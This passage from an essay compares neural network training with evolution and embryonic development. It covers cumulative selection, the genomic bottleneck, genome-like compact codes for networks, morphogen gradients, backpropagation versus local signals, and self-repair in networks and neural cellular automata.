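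Arthur argues that adaptation does not need a population. He describes a lock with 23 wheels of 26 letters each and a target phrase. Finding the phrase by guessing all 23 letters at random, once per second, would take about 10²⁵ years. If each correct letter stays in place while the other wheels keep spinning, the search takes about ten minutes, with only one lock and no reproduction. Arthur calls this "cumulative selection" and says it requires random variation, states that last for different lengths of time, and enough memory for changes to build on each other. His examples include neural networks, but also aspen groves and the whole Earth. If training belongs on that list, it shares cumulative selection with evolution, but none of the mechanisms that involve genes.

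Mutations are also undirected, whereas the gradient points towards lower loss, but selection can still move a population's average almost as a gradient step would. Take the earlier toy network with the loss L = (w − 3)², and imagine a population in which half the networks have w = −0.1 and half have w = 0.1. Their losses are 9.61 and 8.41. Suppose each network's number of offspring is proportional to exp(−L). No individual network moves towards lower loss, but those with w = 0.1 leave 3.3 times as many offspring as the others, so the average weight moves from 0 to 0.054. A gradient step from 0, with a learning rate equal to the population's variance of 0.01, moves the weight to 0.06. With weights of −0.01 and 0.01, the two results agree to within about 0.1 percent.

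Biologists have described evolution in terms of gradients for decades. In Russell Lande's equation from the 1970s, the change in a population's average traits equals their genetic variance multiplied by the gradient of the logarithm of average fitness. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) proved a related result in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* for a single network that undergoes random mutations, each kept or rejected according to its effect on the loss. When the mutations are very small, this process is equivalent to gradient descent with added noise, which averages out over many runs.

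Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, objects that Whitelam and colleagues took their rule for accepting mutations from physics, and he derives gradient methods from population genetics instead. He divides a large asexual population into small groups that drift at random. The groups add up correctly to the whole only if, to a close approximation,

variance of the drift = variance added by mutation − growth in the group's own variance.

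The variance of the drift must equal the variance that mutation adds per generation minus the growth in the group's variance. If mutation adds 0.010 and the group's variance grows by 0.004, the drift must have a variance of 0.006. With noise that follows this rule, stochastic gradient descent faithfully simulates asexual evolution. The noise in ordinary training comes from the choice of batches and need not follow this rule. Adam, a widely used optimizer, also needs a change to its momentum term, which carries part of earlier steps into the current one. The mathematics therefore connects asexual evolution to a modified form of training, and it does not extend to sexual reproduction.

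Even where the average direction is the same, what gets adjusted may differ. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of If Anyone Builds It's online material for a 2025 book on the dangers of AI, stresses that natural selection adjusts a small genome that has to build a whole brain, while gradient descent adjusts every weight directly. Looking friendly helped our ancestors survive. Genes that produce real friendship are a simple way to look friendly, because a genome has no room for a complete guide to faking it. A network has room for a huge number of conversational patterns, so training it in a simulated tribe gives no reason to expect it to develop human friendship.

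This argument identifies a difference that the conclusion depends on, as Hesse's account of analogy requires. It is weaker as evidence about networks, because it includes no experimental results and *If Anyone Builds It* itself describes biologists' explanations of how such traits evolved as guesses.

### What each comparison gains and loses

| Comparison | Organism | Genome | Environment | Time |
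|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training as evolution | Network at one step | Its weights | Data and loss | Steps are generations |
| Training as learning | Network as a brain | Architecture | Data | The run is part of a lifetime |
| Buckman | Model in one session | Trained weights | Training data, then the prompt | The run is evolution, a session is a lifetime |
| Kaznatcheev and Kording | Trained model | Written algorithm | Data and the research field | Years of papers are evolution, a run is development |

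Treating training as evolution removes most of the five differences between embryos and networks. Like a network, a lineage starts without instructions for its final form and has no adult form to reach. Reproductive success, like the loss, is a single measure for a whole individual, and the population's variance acts like the learning rate. Only the order of experience still differs, since animals partly choose their surroundings. But the comparison also introduces new differences, because training has no population, offspring or recombination. Buckman's version removes and introduces the same differences for the training run, and it also leaves out the embryo.

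Comparing training with learning removes the difference in endpoint, because brains keep changing throughout life, and the architecture can stand in for what a newborn inherits. The other three differences remain, and the comparison adds another, in the amount of data. Kaznatcheev and Kording's evolutionary account includes a counterpart to the genome, with the optimizer settings belonging either to that counterpart or to development. They still have to explain the single loss, the engineers' control over the data and the arbitrary end of training, as well as a form of heredity without known genes.

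Olah, writing as colah, makes a more modest claim for such comparisons. He says they are good for generating ideas, but that readers should take them "with a big grain of salt". He got one such idea from comparing a network to an ecosystem. If two circuits compute nearly the same thing, the better one may leave the other with less and less gradient to maintain it, until training reuses the weaker circuit's neurons. He wonders whether larger networks therefore have a greater variety of features, as some ecosystems have more species, or just larger circuits. Researchers could test this by comparing networks of several sizes, and the result would be just as informative to someone who had never thought of a network as an ecosystem.

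## Whether a network has anything like a genome or a body plan

An embryo inherits its genome from its parents. Natural selection shaped that genome over many generations, and the embryo's cells share it and keep using it throughout development. An ordinary neural network has no equivalent. Before training, it has an architecture and random weights, and neither records what earlier networks learned.

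A full counterpart to a genome would be present in every part of the network, remain in use throughout training, be inherited from earlier networks through selection, and influence what kind of network forms. Several things have some of these properties.

### Candidates for the genome

The architecture resembles the part of a genome that wires a brain. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, gives the example of convolutional networks, where each neuron receives input from a small patch of an image and the same weights serve every patch. This suits images because an object can appear anywhere in them. Zador would expect such a constraint to come from evolution in an animal. But an architecture leaves most of the outcome open. The same transformer can learn to predict English or computer code, whereas a cat's egg cannot become a dog. Engineers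 also supply the architecture ready-made. Erden and Faltings (2025), in *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation*, criticize most attempts to give networks more structure for imposing rigid parts instead of letting the structure form by itself.

The random starting weights are a weaker candidate. Training uses them once and then overwrites them, and networks trained from different random seeds usually end up with similar abilities.

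The training code stays in use throughout training because it computes every step. Researchers also copy and modify each other's code, which is why Kaznatcheev and Kording treat the written algorithm as a genome. But the code is outside the network, which no longer needs it once training ends. The same code also produces a very different network when it is run on different data.

In *Embryology of AI*, a podcast interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Jesse Hoogland, first author on the study that found five stages in a small language model, lists three inputs to every learning process: the architecture, the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) and the training data. He considers the data the most important because it leads different models to learn different algorithms. This is a claim about what makes models differ, and it is most plausible when their architectures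 and optimizers are similar, as they are for many language models.

Closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows. According to Zador, pups raised by foster mothers of another species still grow up to dig like their biological parents, so the difference is inherited. Between two networks of the same architecture, nearly all of the difference would come from training data. Training data therefore influences the outcome as a genome does, but it lies outside the network, the network does not pass it on, and people wrote most of it for other purposes. Zador's explanation is that training has to do what both evolution and learning do for animals. He suggests that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name as "supervised learning", the usual term for training on labelled examples.

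The last candidate for a genome is the weights. A transformer applies the same weights at every position in a text. If pieces of text are the cells, as in Wang and colleagues' scheme, then every cell does share one set of instructions and uses it differently depending on its surroundings. But the weights start out random and training sets their values, whereas an embryo's genome is complete at fertilization.

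### How much information each source can hold

Comparing sizes helps show where the information in a finished structure comes from. In this table, the sizes of the script and the text collection are assumed values that are plausible for a model with 7 billion weights.

| Item | Size in gigabytes |
|---|---|
| Human genome | 0.75 |
| List of all connections in a human brain | 460,000 |
| Training script | 0.0001 |
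| Training text (2 trillion tokens at 4 bytes) | 8,000 |
| Trained weights (7 billion at 2 bytes) | 14 |

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes 2 bits to record, so the genome can hold about 6 billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes. Zador puts the human brain at 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, or at least 10¹⁴ connections. Identifying one neuron among 10¹¹ takes log₂(10¹¹) ≈ 37 bits, so listing the target of each of 10¹⁴ connections would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Zador writes "at least six orders of magnitude", which is slightly more than his figures give. *Lost in translation* uses a much lower estimate of one bit per connection, and the genome is still too small by a factor of about 17,000.

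Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. It applies only to large brains. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a table with one bit for every pair needs about 90,000 bits. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* that the worm's genome can hold about 200 million bits. A larger genome would not easily remove the bottleneck for a large brain. One lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours, but even 40 human genomes would be about 15,000 times too small for Zador's list.

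A genome holds too little information to list every connection in a large brain, so it must encode rules for wiring. Such rules can be very short. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" specifies a grid of any size. Evolved rules can evidently produce complex behaviour, since a colt can walk within hours of birth and a spider can hunt from the start. *Lost in translation* concludes from the shortage of information that much of the brain's architecture cannot be the same in everyone. The shortage alone doesn't show this, because the grid rule would produce the same grid in every individual. The conclusion also requires that real wiring is too irregular for short rules to capture, in which case chance and experience could supply the irregular details.

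The network's weights are 140,000 times larger than the script. This gap resembles another bottleneck, but the weights get their useful structure from the text, which is about 570 times larger than they are, rather than from rules. If engineers run the script with a seed and no data, they get 14 gigabytes of random numbers that predict nothing. Training therefore compresses a large collection into a smaller one, whereas development expands a small specification into a large structure.

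A mutation in one wiring rule can change millions of connections in a coordinated way. Changing one training document out of billions is unlikely to do the same, but changing one line of the training script can affect every weight.

All these sizes are upper limits on useful information. Much DNA may do nothing for the brain, and Shuvaev and colleagues cite work in which removing 90 percent of a network's weights hardly reduced its accuracy. Even after large corrections, though, the text would still be larger than the weights, and the genome would still be too small to list the connections.

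### The genome is not a blueprint

In *The Genomic Code*, Mitchell and Cheney (2024) give three reasons why the genome is not a blueprint of the finished animal. Parts of a genome do not correspond to parts of the body the way parts of a blueprint correspond to parts of a building. A blueprint shows the finished product but not how to build it, whereas development is a process of building. A blueprint also fixes the details, yet genetically identical animals turn out differently even when researchers raise them in effectively identical conditions.

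They prefer the comparison with a recipe, in which the cook sets up the conditions and the chemistry of baking determines much of the result, but they consider it too vague to build models on. Supporters of developmental systems theory, a school of thought in biology and philosophy, go further. They regard the genome as one of many resources that an organism inherits, alongside the egg cell, the surroundings and, in some species, culture, and they give none of these a privileged role.

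If they are right, Hoogland's list of three inputs is more like a biologist's list than it first seems. Neither the animal nor the network would have a single source of instructions, so the lack of a genome in the network would be less surprising. But the comparison becomes easier partly because the standard is lower, and almost anything that forms from several inputs would meet it. Mitchell and Cheney find the theory "decidedly vague". It also has to account for the deer mice, whose burrows follow their genes even when their foster mothers belong to another species.

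Mitchell and Cheney compare the genome to part of an autoencoder, a machine learning model with two halves. In an autoencoder trained on pictures of horses, the encoder squeezes each picture through a narrow layer into a short list of numbers, and the decoder turns such a list back into a picture. In a variational autoencoder, the list gives ranges of values, so the decoder can produce new horses that differ in detail. In the analogy, evolution is the encoder, the genome is the list and the developing embryo is the decoder. The numbers act together, much as many genes jointly affect most traits, so no single number stands for the tail.

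Mitchell and Cheney's proposal gives the genome a counterpart in a network, but it does not help the comparison between embryos and training. It matches the learning algorithm to evolution, and development to running the decoder after training has finished. They also note that an autoencoder's decoder already exists when it receives the list, whereas an embryo has to build its decoder as it goes, by making new cells that read the genome differently. Even in the fertilized egg, the packaging of the DNA makes some stretches accessible and others not.

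Given the biologists' objections, neither an embryo nor an untrained network contains a description of what it will become, so this is not a difference between them. They still differ because an embryo has a compact, inherited resource that its cells use throughout development, and an ordinary network lacks one.

### Networks grown from a compact code

Engineers can give a network something like a genome. Shuvaev and colleagues used a small network for this purpose. It takes labels for two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them, so applying it to every pair generates all the weights of a larger network. The researchers trained the larger network briefly on its task, trained the small one to reproduce the resulting weights, and then used it to generate the larger network again. They repeated this cycle 500 times.

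One task was MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits on which guessing gives 10 percent accuracy. The larger network had 636,010 parameters and reached 98 percent with ordinary training. A "genome" of 1,973 parameters, a 322-fold compression, generated a network that scored 94 percent without further training. With 613 parameters, a 1,038-fold compression, the score was 79 percent. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, a 92-fold compression gave 76 percent, against 89 percent for a fully trained network. Shuffling the generated weights for the digits reduced accuracy to chance, so the accuracy depended on how the weights were arranged. Shuffled weights still sped up later learning, which suggests that weights of suitable sizes help on their own.

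Zador, who was on the team, had suggested that a narrow bottleneck might favour general solutions. The results were mixed. A code learned from digits did not help with pictures of clothing and slightly slowed learning. A code learned from the colour photographs helped with house numbers as much as copying all the weights did, although the code was 92 times smaller than the weights. In a simulation of a running cheetah, uncompressed networks often learned to tumble or slide on their backs, while networks from a compact code ran normally. In the photograph experiment, however, the generated networks started from a better position than random ones but learned no faster.

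This shows that many trained networks could come from a much smaller code, but it doesn't make training resemble development. The code has no further role once it sets the initial weights. It also changes in response to what each larger network learned, so acquired traits pass to the next generation. Shuvaev and colleagues call this biologically unrealistic. The compression is also far below the brain's factor of 600,000.

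Barabási and Beynon (2021), in *Complex Computation from Developmental Priors*, used a rule closer to the biology of wiring. They described a network's weights as

W = X O Xᵀ

where X records how active each gene is in each neuron, O records how strongly each pair of genes promotes a connection, and Xᵀ is X with rows and columns exchanged. (The neurons at the two ends of a connection can have separate versions of X.) Training adjusts X and O instead of the weights. In the most compact version, a neuron's gene activity depends on its position, as it often does in an embryo. This version scored above 80 percent on MNIST with roughly 0.025 percent of the usual parameters, which is about 160 numbers in place of 622,000.

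The team compared this with a random-basis encoding, which has no biology in it. It confines the weights to a few randomly chosen directions and learns only how far to move along each. With the same number of parameters, it did about as well on this network, so the extreme compression mostly reflects how easy the digits are rather than the power of developmental rules. Another test gives the biological version better support. The team trained networks on pictures of clothing, froze the first layer and trained the rest on digits. Standard networks scored less than 70 percent, while networks with position-dependent genes scored 80 to 90 percent. Even without training on clothing, the position-dependent first layer beat the standard one, so part of the benefit comes from the rule itself.

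Evolution can also choose the starting weights directly. In one simulation, networks learned to match items to their attributes, and those that learned best had the most offspring. The offspring inherited their parents' weights from before learning, with small random changes, so nothing learned passed to the next generation. After 4,000 generations, the networks were no better at the task before learning, but they mastered it in about 150 passes through the data, compared with about 1,600 for ordinary networks. Shuvaev and colleagues instead found a better start without faster learning. A genome-like stage could evidently provide either benefit, but offspring in the first simulation inherited the full list of weights, so there was no bottleneck and no process of development.

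The most literal attempt to give a network a genome grows a circuit from one cell. *Structure as Computation* (Zhou, 2026) derives simple on-off rules for 15 genes from measurements of developing mouse cells. In the simulation, a stem cell divides, and its descendants move, specialize and connect. This produced 5,000 cells, but only 85 became mature neurons. After one pass through the MNIST training set, a network containing these neurons scored 92.15 percent, and typical runs scored between 89 and 94 percent. Zhou concludes that developmental rules produce circuits that learn exceptionally fast.

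The controls are too weak for that conclusion. Zhou reports that a random circuit of the same density doesn't learn as quickly as the grown one, but he gives no score for it after one pass. Both circuits are at chance before training. He also cites no source for his claim that ordinary networks of this size need five to ten passes to reach 90 percent. The connections between the network's 85 neurons stay fixed, while training adjusts more than 67,000 weights that lead into and out of them. The input can also reach the output without using the grown connections, so setting those connections to zero would leave an ordinary trainable network with 85 hidden neurons. Training that network for one pass would show how much the simulated development contributes. Zhou also counts 200,400 synapses without explaining the number, though 85 neurons have only 7,225 possible pairings, even counting both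 directions and connections from a neuron to itself.

Other projects aim to make the compact code do more than set initial weights. *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026) studies networks that grow on a grid under the control of simulated morphogens, signalling chemicals whose local concentration affects what each cell becomes. *Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development* (2026) describes an evolved generator that takes an animal's age as an input and produces the wiring for that age, so the code stays in use as the body grows. In neural cellular automata, every cell of a grid runs its own copy of one learned rule. These systems have something like a genome because their designers added it, so they are poor evidence about networks without one.

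### What a recurring layout shows

In biology, a body plan is a spatial layout that a whole group of animals shares. Fish, birds and mammals live in very different surroundings, but they all have a backbone and a head at one end because they inherited this layout from common ancestors. Wang and colleagues use the term for a layout that recurred across four training seeds in their maps of a small language model.

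Those four networks had no common ancestor, and Wang and colleagues attribute the recurring layout to the networks' shared architecture and data. Shared conditions predict such a layout just as strongly as a plan does, so its recurrence is not evidence for a plan.

Part of the layout may come from how it was measured. The long body of the "rainbow serpent" was already there at step 900, when its points showed little separation by token type. All sixteen numbers for a token depend on how that token's loss responds to disturbances, so tokens whose loss is generally sensitive may get large values from every head. That could stretch the map in one direction whatever the network has learned. Wang and colleagues could check this by mapping an untrained network.

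Some groups of tokens stayed together across the larger Pythia models, which differ in size but learned from the same text. This suggests that, among the remaining causes, the text matters more than the exact architecture. The evidence is limited, though, because the models are all transformers with the same tokenizer.

A better experiment would resemble the one with the deer mice. Researchers could take two clearly different architectures and two very different collections of text, and train each of the four combinations from several seeds, using the same tokenizer throughout. They would then map the same test sentences in every network. Networks with different numbers of heads produce lists of different lengths, so the comparison should use the distances between tokens instead of the lists. If the layout depends on the text, networks trained on the same text will resemble each other even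 when their architectures differ. If it depends on the architecture, the networks that share an architecture will be the similar ones. Repeating part of the experiment with a second tokenizer would show whether features such as the spacing fin depend on how the text was split.

None of these outcomes would establish a plan in the biological sense, which requires something already present in the network to guide what forms later. To test for one, researchers could load a checkpoint from about step 9,000, scramble the early layout and continue training on the same text. As in the milk-teeth example, they would compare the result with copies damaged equally by random noise. If the usual layout returns in both cases, text and architecture are enough to rebuild it, and there is no need to suppose that the network stores a plan. If it returns only in the copies with random noise, the early layout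 helps organize the later one, and "body plan" would describe more than a recurring pattern.

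## One loss for the whole network and local signals between cells

Neither an embryo nor an untrained network contains a description of its finished form, so each part needs guidance as the form develops. Cells get this guidance mostly from signals in their surroundings, and weights get it from the loss.

### How a cell's position affects its fate

Suppose that cells at one end of a tissue steadily produce a morphogen (a signalling molecule that influences cell fate), that it spreads by diffusion, and that a fixed fraction of it breaks down every minute. The concentration then settles into the curve

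c(x) = c₀ · e^(−x/d)

where x is the distance from the source, c₀ is the concentration at the source, and d is the distance over which the concentration falls to 37 percent. Faster diffusion makes d longer, and faster breakdown makes it shorter. *Scaling of morphogenetic patterns in reaction-diffusion systems* gives Bicoid, a protein in the early fruit fly embryo, as the typical example. Biologists call such a curve a gradient too, but it describes a change across space and has nothing to do with the gradient of a loss.

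In Lewis Wolpert's "French flag" model, a cell's fate depends on how the morphogen concentration around it compares with certain thresholds. Suppose the concentration is c₀ = 100 at the source and decays exponentially with a decay length d of 100 µm, and that cells become blue above a concentration of 50, white between 20 and 50, and red below 20. *Read-Out of Dynamic Morphogen Gradients on Growing Domains* gives the position of each boundary as d × ln(c₀/threshold), so the boundaries are at about 69 and 161 µm. A cell at 100 µm is exposed to a concentration of 37 and becomes white, whatever the other cells do. If the source doubles its output, both boundaries move outward by 100 × ln 2, or about 69 µm, to 139 and 230 µm.

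Real embryos are less sensitive than this. Briscoe and Small (2015), in *Morphogen rules*, report that fly embryos whose peak Bicoid concentrations differ by up to fivefold all grow into fertile adults in the laboratory. When researchers change the amount of Bicoid, the boundaries at first shift almost as far as the simple model predicts, but within minutes they move back towards their usual positions. The genes that Bicoid activates also repress one another, so the final boundaries depend on these interactions as well as on Bicoid concentration.

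Reyes, Lander and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic readout of the Hh gradient in the Drosophila wing disc*, measured how far boundaries move in the wing disc, the pouch of cells in a fly larva that grows into a wing. They compared larvae with one copy of the gene for the morphogen Hedgehog to larvae with two. In their simplest model, d is 12 µm and 21 µm for the boundaries of two genes. If one copy produces half the protein, these boundaries should move by 8.3 and 14.6 µm. They moved by 1.66 µm, less than the width of a cell, and 4.44 µm. Hedgehog makes cells produce more of the receptor that removes it, and this feedback limits the effect of a change in dose. The boundary that forms after the receptor has built up moved less, as the team had predicted.

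Local reactions can adjust a pattern to the length of a tissue without any cell measuring that length. Mosby and Hadjivasiliou (2026), in *Position-dependent feedback drives scaling and robustness of morphogen gradients*, modelled a morphogen and an "expander", a second molecule that slows the morphogen's breakdown. The morphogen suppresses production of the expander, so the expander comes mainly from cells far from the morphogen's source. A longer tissue has more of these cells, and the extra expander stretches the morphogen gradient. In some versions of the model, all the pattern's boundaries kept nearly the same relative positions when the tissue doubled in length.

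### How an error reaches an early weight

Backpropagation is the standard method of computing the gradient of a loss. Suppose a chain of two weights, w₁ followed by w₂, turns an input x into the output y = w₂·w₁·x. Let x and the target both be 1, both weights be 0.5, and the loss be ½(y − 1)². Running the chain forwards gives an output of 0.25 and an error, y − 1, of −0.75. Backpropagation works backwards from this error, multiplying it by w₂ to get −0.375 and then by the input to w₁, which is 1. The gradient for w₁ is therefore −0.375, so training raises w₁.

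If w₂ is 0.1 instead, the output falls to 0.05 and the error grows to −0.95, but the gradient for w₁ shrinks to −0.095. If w₂ is −0.5, the gradient for w₁ is +0.625, and training lowers w₁. The weight w₁ and its input are the same in all three cases, so the correction differs only because the later weight w₂ and the output error differ. In the French flag model, by contrast, a concentration of 37 makes a cell white regardless of what later happens elsewhere in the embryo.

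Part of the calculation is local, however. The gradient for any weight is the activity that enters through it multiplied by an error signal for the neuron it leads to. *Curl Descent* (Ninou, Kadmon and Cayco-Gajic, 2025) points out that this resembles a Hebbian rule, in which a connection changes according to the activity of the neurons at its two ends. If each neuron received the right error signal, its incoming weights could change using only information available at that neuron. Delivering the signals is the difficult part, because each neuron needs its own, which depends on how that neuron affects the output.

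Delivering the loss would be much simpler, since it is the same number everywhere. In the chain above, raising w₁ by 0.01 lowers the loss from 0.2813 to 0.2775. Dividing the change by 0.01 gives −0.374, almost exactly the gradient, without a backward pass. But a network with three million weights would need three million such trials for a single step, or would have to rely on noisy estimates from changing many weights at once. *A Unified Perspective on Optimization in Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (García Fernández, Ahmad and van Gerven, 2025) argues that brains may learn in this second way, by combining local activity with widely broadcast feedback, and reports that recent methods of this kind can compete with backpropagation in artificial networks. If brains do learn this way, networks differ less from brains than from embryos in this respect.

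### Signals that cross the whole body

Embryos also have signals that act over longer distances. An organizer, a small group of cells, directs the development of the tissue around it, and hormones can reach every organ. The best candidate for something like a global error signal is Dilp8, a hormone in fly larvae.

Damaged or slow-growing discs release Dilp8, which acts on neurons in the brain that carry a receptor called Lgr3. *Eiger/TNFα-mediated Dilp8 and ROS production coordinate intra-organ growth in Drosophila* describes how these neurons reduce the production of ecdysone, a hormone that promotes growth and triggers metamorphosis. This delays metamorphosis and slows the growth of the undamaged discs, which gives the damaged disc time to catch up. When researchers blocked Dilp8 in the slow-growing tissue, the other organs grew at their normal rate, according to *Growth and Maturation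 in Development*. *Dilp8 requires the neuronal relaxin receptor Lgr3* reports that disabling the receptor suppressed the delay in metamorphosis. Mice may have a similar mechanism, since inhibiting growth in one limb also reduces bone growth in the opposite limb.

*Systemic signalling and local effectors in developmental stability, body symmetry, and size* (Juarez-Carreño, Morante and Dominguez, 2018) connects these findings to a 1963 proposal that the brain contains a "sizostat", which detects a mismatch in growth and adjusts the growth rate to correct it. This is a counterexample to the idea that development uses only local signals, but it differs from backpropagation because Dilp8 leads to a general slowdown. Cells may respond to the slowdown in different ways, but nothing in these experiments indicates that each cell receives a correction based on its own contribution to the mismatch.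 Backpropagation can raise one weight and lower its neighbour in response to the same error.

Evolution also applies a global criterion to the local rules of development, which persist if together they produce an animal that reproduces. Yuan (2020), in *New Hinton Nature Paper Revisits Backpropagation*, quotes a similar argument about the brain from Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues, that evolution would favour genes that bring its learning close to computing gradients. But selection works across generations and cannot correct an embryo while it develops. The remaining difference is therefore narrower than "global versus local". As far as anyone knows, no process measures the error of a whole embryo and sends each cell its own correction.

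### Whether the learning rule changes the course of training

Changing the learning rule can show which conclusions depend on this difference. Cao, Summerfield and Saxe did this in *Characterizing emergent representations in a space of candidate learning rules* (2020), using a small network that learned which of 15 properties belong to each of eight plants and animals. One setting controlled how strongly the output layer fed back to the hidden layer, and another controlled the amount of Hebbian learning. Gradient descent corresponds to one combination of these settings.

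Under many of the rules, the network eventually made no errors on the training data, but it learned in different ways. Under gradient descent, it separated plants from animals first and then made finer distinctions, a pattern known as progressive differentiation. Its error fell in four distinct stages, and it made temporary mistakes like those of a child who thinks worms have bones because most animals do. Under a rule that resembles predictive coding, in which the output layer inhibits the hidden layer, the network learned all but the finest distinctions at about the same time. With strong Hebbian learning, it learned quickly, but its hidden layer did not reflect the hierarchy of plants and animals.

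Progressive differentiation also appeared under learning rules other than gradient descent. One was contrastive Hebbian learning, which compares the network's activity when its output is free with its activity when the output is held at the correct answer. Each weight changes according to the activity of the two units it connects in each condition. Progressive differentiation therefore does not require a separate backward calculation, but the correct answer must still influence the hidden layer.

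The design of the task partly explains this result. Each plant or animal was represented by a single active input, so a robin's input was no more like a canary's than like an oak's. Only the properties contained the hierarchy, and a rule driven mainly by the inputs was unlikely to learn it. Cao and colleagues accept that Hebbian learning might produce progressive differentiation if the inputs were also hierarchical, as they are in photographs, where robins look more like canaries than like oaks. The network was also linear, so its neurons only added up weighted inputs. The experiment still shows that equal final performance is no evidence of a similar learning history, which matters for any comparison that relies on stages.

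Ninou and colleagues studied learning that does not follow the gradient of any loss. They reversed the sign of the updates for some of the neurons, because connections in the brain can respond in opposite ways to the same activity. If w₁ in the two-weight chain follows the gradient in very small steps and w₂ takes its steps with the sign reversed, the sum w₁² + w₂² stays constant. When both weights start at 0.5, this sum is 0.5, so their product can never exceed 0.25 and the output never reaches the target of 1. But when w₁ starts at 0.2 and w₂ at 2, the weights settle at about 0.51 and 1.94, and the output is correct.

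In larger linear networks, learning still worked with some updates reversed if the hidden layer was much wider than the input. Up to half of the output layer's updates could be reversed before the correct solutions became unstable. Beyond the limits, some networks learned chaotically and performed badly. In certain nonlinear networks, the altered rule was faster than gradient descent because the loss could rise temporarily and the weights could escape from a flat region. This weakens the claim that effective learning must reduce the loss at every step. It is weaker evidence that networks can learn without a global signal, since even the reversed updates use the error at the output.

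Learning rules that rely more on local signals have also had trouble with harder tasks. In 2018, Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues found in *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* that many alternatives to backpropagation did well on handwritten digits, but two prominent families did significantly worse than backpropagation on photographs. The newer methods that García Fernández and colleagues review have narrowed this gap in some networks.

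### Local rules that a global loss has trained

The cells of a neural cellular automaton share one local rule, which researchers train with a global loss. *On Growth and Form, and Function* (2026) writes the rule as

xᵢ(t + 1) = xᵢ(t) + f(states of cell i and its neighbours)

where xᵢ(t) is the list of numbers that describes cell i at step t, and f is a small neural network. In *Growing Neural Cellular Automata* (2020), which introduced the growing version, the grid starts with one active cell and develops into a picture. To train the rule, researchers let the picture grow, compare it with a target, and use backpropagation through all the growth steps to adjust f. After training, the loss plays no further part, and each cell depends only on its neighbours.

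These systems show that a global loss and local signals can work together at different times. Training corresponds to evolution, as in Mitchell and Cheney's comparison with an autoencoder, and the growth of the picture after training corresponds to development.

An animal's egg is less uniform than the automaton's single starting cell. The mother often places molecules unevenly in the egg, and this "pre-pattern" gives the embryo information about position before its cells begin to interact. In *Learning Developmental Scaffoldings to Guide Self-Organisation*, Montero, Najarro and colleagues (2026) added a second network that creates a pre-pattern for the automaton. They trained both networks together to produce 20 emojis, using only the error in the final picture.

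The pre-pattern made the system more reliable. During training, each cell had a 75 percent chance of updating at each step. When the team then lowered this chance to as little as 25 percent, the pictures hardly got worse, while those from an automaton without a pre-pattern quickly broke down. This advantage depended on training with unreliable cells. If every cell had always updated during training, both systems did badly once cells became unreliable, and they did not differ significantly. Pre-patterns also let a system of about 1,400 parameters store up to 16 pictures with less loss of quality than a system of about 1,500 parameters without them.

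Most pre-patterns were only rough versions of the final pictures, and a more powerful pre-pattern network didn't make them much more similar. Montero and colleagues conclude that a good pre-pattern makes the right path easier to follow, even if it does not start the system closer to its target. When the system grew from an egg-shaped patch, every run produced wavy stripes like those of gene activity in early fly embryos. The team infers that such stripes are probably close to optimal and that evolution selected them for this reason. But the pre-pattern network is built from sine functions, which produce waves easily and may partly explain the stripes. They cannot be the whole explanation, because the stripes did not appear in the version without growth. Repeating the experiment with a different kind of pre-pattern network would show how much the sine functions contributed.

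### Damage and repair

If local signals make embryos good at repair, we might expect networks trained on a global loss to repair themselves poorly. Developing animals can recover from severe damage. Juarez-Carreño and colleagues cite experiments in which radiation or chemicals killed up to 75 percent of the cells in fly discs, and the flies still grew into nearly normal adults. If researchers prevent cells in part of a disc from dividing, that part can still reach its usual size with fewer, larger cells. Long-distance signals such as Dilp8 also contribute to repair. After flies without Dilp8 ate a chemical that damages DNA, errors in the pattern and growth of their wings increased sixfold.

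A trained transformer cannot replace a missing part, because running it does not change its weights, but the remaining parts sometimes compensate immediately. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers disabled one attention layer of a language model, another layer made up for some of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and could have prepared it for damage. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) tested individual attention heads in a Pythia model with one billion weights, using the 2 percent of tokens, out of a million, on which each head had the largest direct effect. Other parts of the model partly compensated for the loss of many heads in the later layers, but disabling those heads still changed the model's predictions by a small, noticeable amount.

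Here the network's existing parts compensate for the loss, whereas a fly disc grows new cells. The network would need more training to rebuild what it lost. But a finished network is a poor counterpart to an embryo in this respect, because the process that formed it has stopped. A network damaged partway through training is a fairer comparison, because it continues to receive corrections.

Neural cellular automata help separate the effect of local rules from the effect of a process that keeps running. The eight automata in *Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance* (2026), each with about 500 living cells, regrew missing areas after training that included random circular damage. *Texture Regenerating and Grafting Using Genome-Driven Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) reports that an automaton for a single texture could repair it without training on damaged examples,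 while one for several textures needed that training. In *A New Kind of Network?* (2026), an automaton recovered after researchers erased half of its texture, and it recovered better when its cells received more information about their neighbours.

Some systems also repair damage that was not part of their training. *Smart Cellular Bricks for Decentralized Shape Classification and Damage Recovery* (2025) describes bricks that communicate only with their neighbors. They learned to identify the direction of damage with more than 90 percent accuracy, and the same system could guide the rebuilding of most shapes from a few bricks. However, *Mixtures of Neural Cellular Automata* (2025) found that a standard automaton could move further and further from its target after a disturbance. Automata that combined several rules returned to the target, though noise across the whole picture did more harm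 than a missing square.

Local rules can repair damage only if they keep running after it occurs and if training or evolution favoured rules that return the system to its usual form. An embryo's ability to recover is therefore weak evidence that a network's global loss makes it fragile.

### What would settle the question

To test whether Dilp8 delivers anything like individual corrections, biologists could damage one disc in a larva that has a second disc too large for its age and a third too small. If Dilp8 slows both undamaged discs by the same proportion, it works as a general brake. If it slows the large disc and speeds up the small one, and blocking Dilp8 removes both effects, the signal is closer to backpropagation than current evidence suggests.

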